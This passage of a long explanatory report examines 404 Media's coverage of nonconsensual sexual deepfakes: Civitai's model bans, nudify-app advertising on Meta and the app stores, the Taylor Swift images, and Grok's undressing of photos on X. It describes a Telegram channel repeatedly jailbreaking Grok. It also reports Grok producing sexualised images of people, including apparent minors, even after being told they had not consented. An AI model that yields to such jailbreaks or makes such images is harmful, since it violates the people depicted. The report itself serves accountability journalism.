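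Their best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Its developer filtered pornography out of the training data for version 2. Users could have put it back by fine-tuning, but few did. Civitai listed only 186 sexual models based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1. The researchers acknowledge that users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons. Version 1 remained available, so the example shows that people prefer the easier tool, but not that they would give up if every tool became harder to use.

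None of these studies measured how many sexual images and videos people made before and after the ban, the figure needed to judge its effect. The ban probably protected some victims better than others. Models of celebrities were popular enough for strangers to save and share, but someone who wants images of a neighbour needs a new model, which they can no longer commission or publish on Civitai. They might still hire a model maker elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found one operation, connected with 668 models, that took orders through an online form with a price list and displayed 914 finished commissions. Those models were mainly pornography and fictional characters, but a similar form could offer models of real people.

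### Payment companies as regulators

Civitai resisted criticism of its models of real people for years, then banned them within weeks when its card payments were at risk. 404 Media described payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish online. The makers of the models had much less money at stake. The Oxford team counted about 1.5 million Buzz in tips to creators of celebrity models, worth roughly $1,500. Bounties for adult content averaged $6. Cutting off Civitai's card payments therefore gave hobbyists little reason to stop making the models.

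Samantha Cole explained on 404 Media's podcast why this power worries her. Banks and card companies class sexual content as high risk, along with gambling and guns. Many don't take the time to separate abuse from lawful work by consenting adults, so they ban both and become "moral arbiters for porn".

404 Media has reported several cases of this. Stripe cut off WishTender, a site where fans buy gifts for sex workers, although the site allowed no nudity or adult words. Yet 404 Media had found Stripe processing payments for Civitai. Fansly, which sells subscriptions to independent creators' pictures and videos, in effect banned furries, a subculture devoted to humanlike animal characters. Fansly said payment processors had classed some furry content as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. Maiberg has also covered the problem outside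 pornography, and his 404 Media author page lists a story about the games marketplace Itch.io headlined *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*.

The order of Civitai's changes supports Cole's objection, because a regulator concerned with consent would have banned models of real women first. In April, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned AI images of hypnosis and incest but only hid and demonetised models of real women.

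Maiberg pointed to another weakness of pressure from payment companies, which sometimes stay away even after a site has fixed every problem. By July Civitai had banned models of real people, but the card companies still wouldn't take it back, and he doubted that Tensor.Art would do any better. A site has less reason to comply if it doesn't expect the payment companies to return.

A defender of the ban could reply to these objections that no public authority had dealt with the problem. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote, no US federal law restricted making sexual deepfakes, and British law covered sharing them but not creating them. A ban on models of real people also does very little harm to lawful adult performers and can protect them. Fourteen of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai depicted people who worked in pornography. Cole herself said that nonconsensual images and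 legal adult content don't belong in the same category.

The payment companies forced a good result on this one rule, but they are still poor regulators. They would be easier to defend if they set hosts a specific condition and restored service to those that met it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a suitable condition, that hosts should require evidence of a real person's consent before accepting a model of them.

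### Civitai after the ban

As of late 2026, Civitai does not appear to have lifted the ban, though it still allows sexual models of invented people. It closed the site to visitors from the United Kingdom on 25 July 2025, according to a list of sites affected by Britain's Online Safety Act. The 2025 version of Wagner and Cetinić's paper cites that list.

Civitai also remains the main host for the wider trade. Wang and colleagues, whose data run to 31 May 2026, searched eight hosts for models openly advertised for a use that at least one major host restricts. They found 23,947, of which 10,678 were on Civitai, including many that its own rules permit. Only 935 of the 23,947 were models of real people, whereas the Oxford team had found more than 34,000 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. The two searches used different methods, and Wang and colleagues would have missed models with innocent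 descriptions. But the difference is consistent with the Zurich team's count of deletions, and suggests that most of the open trade in real people's likenesses has disappeared from the large hosts.

Some models of real people remained, including 16 described as trained on a particular online creator's social media posts. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words such as "undress", "teen", "girl" and "realistic". That count is weak evidence of abuse, because "girl" and "realistic" also describe many harmless models.

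Ghosh and colleagues found in their bounty study that requests for deepfakes, including sexual ones, were still on Civitai more than a year after the site had prohibited them. Many tools from before the ban were also still live when MIT Technology Review covered the study in early 2026.

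## Nudify apps: Instagram advertisements and the app stores

The customer of a nudify app needs only a photograph of a person, while a Civitai user needs a model of her. The people who run these apps therefore need a steady supply of paying customers rather than a community of hobbyists. They found many of those customers through Instagram, Facebook and the Apple and Google app stores, and Maiberg's reporting on nudify apps has mostly been about the companies that run those platforms.

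### From an advertisement to a payment

Some customers go straight to a website. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), which opened a lawsuit over 16 of the most visited sites, describes the usual steps. The user signs in with a Google, Discord or X account, uploads a picture of a clothed woman and gets back a fake nude. The first few images are free, and after that the user buys credits, called "coins" or "gems", through services such as PayPal or with cryptocurrency. The sites claim to require the consent of the person pictured but accept any photograph. One operator promoted its site as a quicker way to get a woman's nudes than taking her on dates. Together the sites had more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024, though one person may account for many visits.

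Other customers find these apps through advertisements. The Apple and Google store listings for Crushmate, an app that Maiberg later investigated, described it as an "AI chat product" for emotional support. Its social media advertisements showed women's clothes disappearing and led to pages where users could upload a photograph and "erase clothes". A subscription cost $9.99 a week. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) found a screenshot of the app's payment records in a trademark application. It showed 4,563 payments by August 2024, or about $45,600 if all were for weekly subscriptions.

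Large companies earn money from nudify apps. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells advertisements for them. Apple and Google approve the apps and take up to 30 per cent of what users spend inside them. 404 Media's *Twitter X now showing ads for nonconsensual AI undress apps* reported that X has sold at least one such advertisement. Advertising reaches people who weren't looking for a nudify app, including teenagers. In a 2024 survey that Maiberg cited, one in ten minors said their friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children.

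### Instagram, Apple and Google in spring 2024

On 22 April 2024, in 404 Media's *Instagram Advertises Nonconsensual AI Nude Apps*, Maiberg reported that Instagram was running advertisements for some of the best-known undressing services. He found them in Meta's Ad Library, a public archive that records who paid for each advertisement and when it ran. One had a picture of Kim Kardashian and the words "Undress any girl for free. Try It.", according to Stanley's *Should creators be concerned about Instagram's AI developments?* The archive showed that Meta had already taken down several such advertisements. Meta removed many others only after Maiberg asked it for comment.

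Three of the advertised products were iPhone apps. Apple didn't respond before the story appeared but asked Maiberg for more information afterwards, according to iMore's *Apple yanks multiple AI nude-generating apps from the iPhone's App Store*. A day later it confirmed that it had removed all three. PhoneArena's *Apple removes three apps from App Store* noted that their App Store listings had described them as "art generators". The advertisements showed that this description was false, but Apple acted only after 404 Media sent it links to the listings and the advertisements.

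Maiberg clearly played a part in these removals, although they involved only three apps. According to MacTech's *Apple removes nonconsensual AI nude apps from its App Store* (2024), Google had recently removed a face-swapping app that advertised on pornography sites, and 404 Media took Apple's and Google's decisions as a sign that the app stores had become more willing to act.

Google changed its advertising rules soon afterwards. Its *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)* (2024), posted on 1 May, prohibited advertisers from promoting AI-generated or altered content that is sexually explicit or contains nudity. The ban covered sites that make deepfake pornography, instructions for making it, and comparisons of such services. From 30 May, Google would suspend violators without warning and never let them advertise again. Maiberg's story about the change emphasised that the ban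 applied even if the advertisement itself wasn't explicit. Orosa reports in *Google Says 'No Way' to Deepfake Ads With New Updates* that a Google spokesperson told 404 Media the company's older policies had "typically prevented" such advertising.

The new rule applies regardless of consent, so it also bars advertisements for AI pornography of invented people. It came nine days after the Instagram story, but there is no evidence that Maiberg's reporting caused it, and a company of Google's size may well have started drafting it earlier.

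Later in 2024 a bipartisan group in Congress wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, citing 404 Media's reporting. According to 404 Media, the lawmakers told Apple's Tim Cook that they were glad the three apps were gone but concerned that Apple hadn't found them itself. App Store review was supposed to catch such apps, so they asked what Apple was doing about the loopholes and what further guidelines it might need. Microsoft received a letter about the use of its image generator to make sexual pictures of Taylor Swift.

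### How much of Crushmate's traffic came from Meta

In January 2025 Maiberg reported on Crushmate, one of a group of nudify apps known as CrushAI. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reported that three of its web domains had received about 240,000 visitors, 90 per cent of them from Facebook or Instagram. Alexios Mantzarlis had published this finding first, in his newsletter Faked Up, using figures from the traffic analysis firm Similarweb. Maiberg credited him, confirmed that the advertisements all led to the same service, and counted about 350 active ones for the three domains and more than 5,000 overall. Most played a video that a woman had posted on Instagram or TikTok, paused it, and showed a fake nude made from that frame.

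The 90 per cent figure is an outside firm's estimate for three domains, a narrower measure than the headline suggests. Crushmate advertised all three on Meta's platforms, so most of their visitors were likely to come from there. Bellingcat later found at least 23 domains with the Crushmate name. The figure also excludes people who found the app in a store, and it doesn't measure how many visitors paid. But it is good evidence that the advertisements worked, because the three domains had very little other traffic.

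Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 11 February. His letter, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), used slightly different figures: four Crush domains had 263,119 visits in December 2024, 237,420 of them from Facebook or Instagram, and Meta had run at least 8,010 advertisements for Crush in the first two weeks of January.

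Durbin gave Meta a month to answer five questions, including how it made sure that advertisers' profiles were legitimate and that their links didn't redirect users to banned products. When Meta detected a nudify advertisement, it sometimes removed the account that had bought it and tried to block other advertisements for the same web address. Maiberg explained in 404 Media's *Senator Pushes Zuckerberg on "Perverse Abuse" of Nudify Ads* that Crushmate responded by opening new accounts and promoting new addresses that redirected to the same service.

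Mantzarlis later thanked Maiberg for "being the reason legislators came across" his findings, writing in Indicator, a publication about digital deception that he now runs with a colleague. His thanks are better evidence of Maiberg's influence than any claim by 404 Media itself, because Mantzarlis did the original work and could have claimed the credit.

### Meta's lawsuit against the maker of CrushAI

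In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company that it said was behind CrushAI. Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) said that Joy Timeline had kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. Meta sought a court order to stop the advertisements and US$289,200 for the cost of investigating and removing them. According to the complaint, which Meta gave to Bellingcat, Joy Timeline had placed more than 87,000 advertisements by February 2025. Maiberg had found just over 5,000 for three domains, so if anything his story understated the size of the campaign.

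On the same day, Meta also said it had developed software to recognise advertisements for nudify apps even when they contained no nudity, and had broken up four networks of accounts that tried to run them. Since March it had shared more than 3,800 web addresses with other technology companies so that they could act too.

The lawsuit could have only a limited effect because a company like Joy Timeline, which had issued shares worth HK$100 (about $13), costs very little to replace. Bellingcat linked two more companies to the apps, one in Hong Kong and one in Wuhan. By mid-June, all the CrushAI sites Bellingcat had identified were offline or showed an "under maintenance" notice after users logged in.

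An unnamed Crushmate representative told Bellingcat that the team had decided to shut down several months before the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 13 active advertisements for a CrushAI site that Mantzarlis quickly found while writing about the lawsuit. He also found more than 100 advertisements for other nudify services.

### The advertisements after June 2025

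The advertising continued despite Meta's new measures. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, an investigation with the American Sunlight Project, found thousands of new advertisements after the June announcement. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 advertisements since February 2026 for websites that promised to undress real people or put them in sexual videos. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them and took no action on the other 1,616.

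A second count, from July 2026, covered apps rather than websites. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, used Meta's records to trace thousands of nudify advertisements to GatherOne, an advertising agency in Beijing. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies are supposed to advertise on them through one of about a dozen agencies that Meta has authorised. Purnell (2026), in *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says*, put GatherOne's total at about 7,600 in recent months. Judging by company names, only about 40 of the advertisements in Indicator's sample appeared to be connected with GatherOne, so the two samples probably overlap very little and the true total is likely well above either.

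TTP also found more than 50 image and video advertisements in Meta's archive that contained AI-generated CSAM, and some of them sent users to nudify apps. By September its count for the year had reached 332, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026). Several of the advertisements had come through Meta's Chinese advertising partners, and TTP matched some of the pictures to photographs of real children.

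Senators kept writing to Zuckerberg in 2026. In April Jon Ossoff (2026) asked how many people Meta employed to find nudify advertisements and how many advertisements it had identified without outside help. In August Mark Warner (2026) asked what each offending advertisement had earned and whether Meta had kept the money. He also asked whether Meta believed it could approve an advertisement and still not know, in the legal sense, what was in it. That question could matter more than the others, because distributing CSAM is a federal crime if a company does it knowingly, and Meta says it reviews advertisements before they run.

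### Is Meta's explanation good enough?

Meta told Maiberg in January 2025 that this is "a highly adversarial space" in which advertisers constantly change their tactics, and it gave Indicator much the same answer in 2026. Some of the evidence supports this. Bellingcat found 158 domains registered to Joy Timeline, at least 29 of which appeared to be for nudify apps. Mantzarlis saw CrushAI use hundreds of advertiser accounts. He also said that many advertisements contain no full nudity, or hide a few nude frames in a longer video, which makes them harder for Meta's software to detect.

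Meta could also fairly point out that outsiders count only the advertisements that get through. If it rejects a hundred for every one it misses, its system works much better than these reports suggest. But only Meta can say how many it rejects, which is one reason Ossoff's question about its own detections was a good one.

Disguise doesn't fully explain what researchers found, however. More than half of the advertisements in Indicator's 2026 count, at least 5,909 of 11,336, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. These advertisers hadn't changed their names, or hadn't changed them enough to keep a small newsroom from recognizing them in Meta's public archive.

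The nonprofit AI Forensics ran a more direct test, which Maiberg described in his January 2025 story. Its researchers uploaded images containing nudity to Facebook and Instagram as ordinary posts, and Meta promptly removed them, so its software could evidently recognise them. When the researchers submitted the same images as advertisements, Meta didn't remove them. Maiberg concluded that Meta applies a different standard when somebody is paying. The test supports his claim that Meta treats advertisements differently, but it doesn't show why. The reason might be poor coordination between two review systems.

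Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters offer some evidence about the reason, at least for Chinese advertisers. About 19 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue from China, roughly $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to the summary in Indicator's *Supercharge your skills for 2026*. The documents also showed that Meta was reluctant to make fixes that could hurt its revenue. Nudify apps can account for only part of that sum, but the same agencies place advertisements for nudify apps and for other banned content, so stricter checks on the agencies would presumably reduce both. A high removal rate is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as TTP's director Katie Paul told Indicator, an advertisement has already reached users and earned Meta money by the time Meta removes it.

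### San Francisco's cases against the operators

Victims can rarely sue the people who run these services. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that a fake nude carries no mark identifying the site that made it. A public authority can sue the sites without tying each one to a particular picture, as City Attorney David Chiu did in August 2024 under California's law against unfair business practices. His case began when two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls who had been victims. Chiu didn't name the article, so the lawsuit can't be credited to 404 Media.

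Briver LLC, which had run two sites, was the first defendant to settle. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating any others. By then, 10 sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some companies that register web addresses had helped take them down.

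Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 Chiu told Mantzarlis that a second defendant had settled and that the number of closed sites had risen to 11 (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). He expected to win against at least three more companies by default and was still trying to serve papers on one defendant. Legal experts warned that the litigation could lead to wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Chiu said he needed more help from the technology companies whose services the operators use.

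### The app stores in 2026

Nearly two years after Apple removed the three apps Maiberg had found, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 64 apps, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both. The group began the research after an outcry over people using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. It found many of the apps by searching the stores for words such as "nudify", and used pictures of AI-generated women for its tests.

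People had downloaded the 64 apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. These totals don't measure how many people used the apps to undress anyone. Many were general video generators or face-swapping apps that most people may have used innocently, and TTP included apps that could only put a woman in a bikini.

Apple and Google have a better excuse than Meta. A reviewer can see that an advertisement shows a woman's clothes disappearing, but a face-swapping app may look harmless until someone uploads a nude picture. Digital Trends' *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* pointed out that a store would now have to work out what an app's AI model can be made to generate after installation. Developers may not know this either. The Polish company behind an app for trying on clothes told TTP that it had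 never intended the app to undress people, and it strengthened its filters.

Yet in TTP's test, that same app blurred the nude picture and displayed a warning about adult content, then let the user tap to see it anyway. A reviewer who ran the same test would have caught this. After TTP sent its list, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31, so the companies could act quickly once an outsider had found them.

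The stores were also leading customers to such apps. In April 2026 TTP searched both stores for terms such as "undress" and tested the apps in the top ten results. About 40 per cent of them could show women nude or scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells those advertisements itself. Samantha Cole appears to have covered the research in 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*. The stores' autocomplete suggested further searches, and 31 of the apps TTP identified had age ratings that made them available to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Because the stores could check every result for the word "nudify", disguise can't explain why an app appears in that search.

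In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google (EPIC, 2026). In mid-July Chiu sent the two companies letters demanding that they remove 13 face-swapping apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. He gave them 28 days to do so and to cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). Apple replied that it had removed three and was in contact with the developers of four others. Google said that it had removed all five, and had already suspended hundreds of nudify apps and restricted searches for "nudify".

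Chiu's letters accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal pornography by hosting the apps, processing the payments and taking a share, TechSpot reported. This argument avoids much of the dispute over how well reviewers can test apps. Apple can plausibly say that it didn't know what a face-swapping app would produce, but it can't plausibly say so if it keeps collecting its share of the subscriptions after Chiu has named the app.

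## Sexual images from mainstream generators: Taylor Swift in 2024, Grok in 2026

Civitai and the nudify apps mostly serve people who want sexual material, but two of the most widely seen waves of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes involved products that large companies offered to everybody. The first, in January 2024, involved Designer, a free image generator from Microsoft. The second, two years later, involved Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Maiberg reported on both by watching people on Telegram. The two companies reacted very differently.

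### How the Taylor Swift images reached X

On 24 January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X. According to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, The Verge counted more than 45 million views for one post, which stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account. NBC New York put the count at 27 million views in 19 hours. NBC couldn't say where the images came from, although a watermark pointed to an old website for fake celebrity nudes.

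Maiberg and Samantha Cole found the same images in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women, where somebody had posted them a day before they flooded X. Members used a free Microsoft image generator, among other tools. After the images went viral, members joked that the attention might get the group shut down.

The dates are good evidence that the images were on Telegram before they were on X. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them further back, to 4chan in early January, and found that they moved from there to Telegram and then to X, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). The 4chan users had been taking part in a challenge to make sexual images of famous women such as singers and politicians. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said Swift wasn't the public figure they targeted most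 often.

The connection with Microsoft is less certain. Maiberg and Cole established that people in the group used Designer, but the summary of their story on Maiberg's 404 Media author page says only that the group "sometimes" used Microsoft's tools, so Designer may not have made these particular pictures. Platformer treated Designer's use as fact, while SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that Designer "appears to have been used".

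### Microsoft's fix

On Friday 26 January, a Microsoft spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was investigating. The spokesperson said Microsoft's rules prohibited adult and nonconsensual intimate content, and that people who repeatedly tried to make it could lose access. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft then added protections to Designer. These included stronger filtering of users' text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE.

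The claim by 404 Media's founders that they "forced Microsoft" to act is fairly well supported, because Microsoft changed the product that Maiberg and Cole had identified while much of the public anger was directed at X. But Microsoft also faced other pressure. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had to answer questions on NBC about the images, and the White House said it was alarmed. Swift's fame gave Microsoft a much stronger reason to act quickly than 404 Media's reporting did.

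X responded by blocking searches for Swift's name, which made the images harder to find but didn't remove them. It restored the searches on 29 January and promised to "continue to be vigilant", the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

### What Maiberg concluded from the affair

That week, in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, Maiberg blamed Marc Andreessen, a16z and others who want AI companies to operate without regulation. He wrote that people would keep abusing AI tools until the makers took safeguards more seriously, or until regulators or "an army of Taylor Swift stans with pitchforks" forced them to. He was confident this would happen, because the people who run AI companies "buckle" once the public sees the results of their ideology.

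A few days later, 404 Media published a gloomier essay, *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*. It appears on Maiberg's author page but is written as "we", on behalf of the site's reporters. They recalled that six years earlier, making a fake of Swift had required thousands of pictures of her face, a powerful computer and a lot of patience. Now anyone could make one with a free tool from a technology giant, or with open-source software and help from a friendly community. The reporters predicted that people would keep making such images of celebrities and private people "until something far worse happens".

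These two views are compatible if public attention leads companies to fix one product at a time. Microsoft gave in to pressure, as the computing company OctoML had a month earlier when it dropped Civitai. But neither company had control over the other tools people could switch to. Platformer thought it all but inevitable that a free, open-source tool would soon make more realistic images than those of Swift.

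The Swift affair was also an easy test of Maiberg's theory. Few victims have as many supporters as Swift, and Microsoft sells software to governments and businesses that don't want to be associated with pornography. Musk had much less to fear from such criticism.

### Grok starts editing other people's photographs

X users were already asking Grok to undress women in May 2025. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at Bellingcat, noticed that when users wrote "remove her clothes" under a woman's photograph, Grok would respond with a picture of her in lingerie or a bikini, though it refused full nudity. Newcombe, writing for Gizmodo, credited 404 Media with breaking the story. Grok then began to refuse similar requests, according to Digital Camera World, so Maiberg's theory still seemed to hold, even for Musk's company.

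In late December X added a feature that let users edit any photograph on the site with Grok. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users were asking it to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses. The women included actresses, influencers and ordinary users of the site.

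Some requests were plainly meant to degrade people. Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal* described a picture of a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini and another of a dead woman's body in a bikini. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, said in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual* that people posted such images publicly to harass, unlike those who use a nudify app for sexual gratification. Abusers used to need separate services to make and share a picture, but Grok let them do both in a reply to the woman's own post, where she was certain to see it.

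In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called the episode an escalation of very old behaviour, similar to sharing stolen private photographs. She is probably right about the motive, but Pfefferkorn's point helps to explain the scale, since many people who would never have looked for a nudify app could now make a fake in seconds on a site they already used.

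Musk didn't give in at first. On 7 and 8 January, he shared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features, according to Indicator. Indicator also cited a CNN report that he had complained in a meeting about the restrictions on Grok's images shortly before the abuse began. Anonymous X employees told the Washington Post that he had loosened rules on sexual material to make X more popular and had ignored internal warnings. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok refused illegal requests and that the company immediately fixed any unexpected result of "adversarial hacking".

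### Inside the Telegram channel

404 Media published Maiberg's main story about Grok, *Inside the Telegram Channel Jailbreaking Grok Over and Over Again*, in January 2026. Jailbreaking means getting an AI system to produce something its filters are supposed to block. Members of the channel repeatedly jailbroke Grok, shared their methods, and made sexual deepfakes far more explicit than the bikini pictures on X. Maiberg called the results "convincing and lurid".

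One member complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts and would ruin it for everyone. He thought such things belonged in private groups. The public scandal threatened these users because it might lead xAI, which makes Grok, to strengthen its filters. His complaint also shows why a decline in abusive pictures on X wouldn't prove that people had stopped making them.

After following this community for a couple of years, Maiberg concluded that nonconsensual sexual images of real people, including minors, are "the cost of doing business with AI image generators". He wrote that some companies prevented abuse better than others, but that Grok's problem would get much worse before it improved.

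The blog Pixel Envy objected to that phrase in *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, pointing out that a company decides what its product can do. A text box that accepts almost any request gives users endless chances to find a weakness, while a tool that only removes objects from photographs gives them very few. This is a good objection if Maiberg meant that abuse is unavoidable. But his remark about some companies doing better suggests a weaker claim, that every general image generator will produce some of these pictures and its maker should expect to deal with them. The Telegram channel is evidence for the weaker claim, although it can't show how common successful jailbreaks were.

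### How many sexualised images Grok made

Four groups tried to measure what Grok was posting on X. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. The researchers found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. These figures describe a sample, so they don't show how many such images Grok made in total.

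Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted the pictures Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for the day, but the hourly figure, which comes to about 160,000 images a day, fits the other evidence much better.

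The New York Times took the total of 4.4 million images from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, all from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the picture was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women, an average of 200,000 a day.

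The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised and used a statistical model to estimate that Grok had made just over three million sexualised images in that period, or about 270,000 a day. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

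These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things over different periods. The Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children. CCDH also used a broad definition of a sexualised image, counting anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' sample begins before the surge, and Oh covered a single day near its height. Despite these differences, the three daily figures are all between 160,000 and 270,000, so Grok was posting sexualised images in very large numbers.

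The figures for children are harder to compare. AI Forensics found that 2 per cent of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's rate. But that 2 per cent wasn't limited to sexualised pictures, and a Google AI model had estimated the ages. CCDH based its total on only 101 pictures, so even if it judged every age correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

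None of the four could establish whether the person in a picture had consented. Indicator noticed adult performers seeking attention by asking Grok to undress them in their own photographs, and some of the people pictured may not be real. The totals therefore overstate the number of nonconsensual images. They also leave out sexual images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, like those Maiberg saw on Telegram, because they cover only what Grok's account posted on X.

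Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending in January 2026. The Times used a separate method and a narrower definition and still found 1.8 million images, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting CCDH.

The Times compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images. The forum hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the rate Oh reported, Grok posted that many sexualised pictures in less than seven hours. But pornographic videos are a more serious violation than most of the bikini pictures, so the comparison is better evidence of Grok's speed and reach than of the harm to each victim.

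### What X's restrictions stopped

X made its first change on the night of 8 January, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* pointed out that anyone with $8 a month could continue as before, and that everyone on X could still see the results. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective". But the number of images fell sharply.

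On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had already dropped from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January, so this second rule can't explain much of the drop. The paywall probably helped, and some users may have become bored with the trend.

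The Times found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rules didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could make far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexual images from Grok that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to the French authorities.

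Journalists also tested the filters. One reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok put him in bikinis and fetish gear, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The service was free, and the website didn't require an account. On 3 February Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images after the agency's reporters told it that the people shown hadn't consented.

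By 19 March only paying subscribers could use Grok's image generator on its website and app, but people were still making sexual deepfakes with it in June.

The results on X support Pixel Envy's view that design matters, since public abuse fell sharply after the company introduced two fairly crude rules. The rules restricted the pictures that most embarrassed the company but did much less about private abuse, where Maiberg's warning applies better.

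### What the Take It Down Act requires

American law changed between the two incidents. When the Swift images appeared, no federal law prohibited publishing sexual deepfakes, and only ten states had any laws on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or more if the victim is a minor.

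Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to offer a way to report such images. Once a victim makes a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can penalise companies that don't comply.

Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who co-sponsored the law, called many of Grok's pictures a "clear violation" of it. This is doubtful for the bikini pictures, because the Act defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows none of these. Indicator also doubted that victims could have such pictures removed. It expected the rule to help with fake nudes, because an audit had found that X reliably removed nonconsensual images reported under copyright law.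 But victims must still find each picture and request its removal after Grok has made it.

Truthdig described another gap in the Act, which punishes the person who publishes an image. Here Grok's account published the image, and Grok isn't a person, so Truthdig concluded that neither the user who typed the request nor xAI could face criminal charges. That conclusion is too strong for xAI, because prosecutors can charge a company. The harder question is whether xAI "knowingly" publishes a picture that its software posts automatically.

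The DEFIANCE Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced days after the Swift images spread, would close part of this gap. It would let victims sue people who make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes of them, so a user could be sued even if Grok posted the image. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, and could use a pseudonym in court. By spring 2026 the Senate had passed the bill, but it hadn't become law.

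### Free-speech objections to the 48-hour rule

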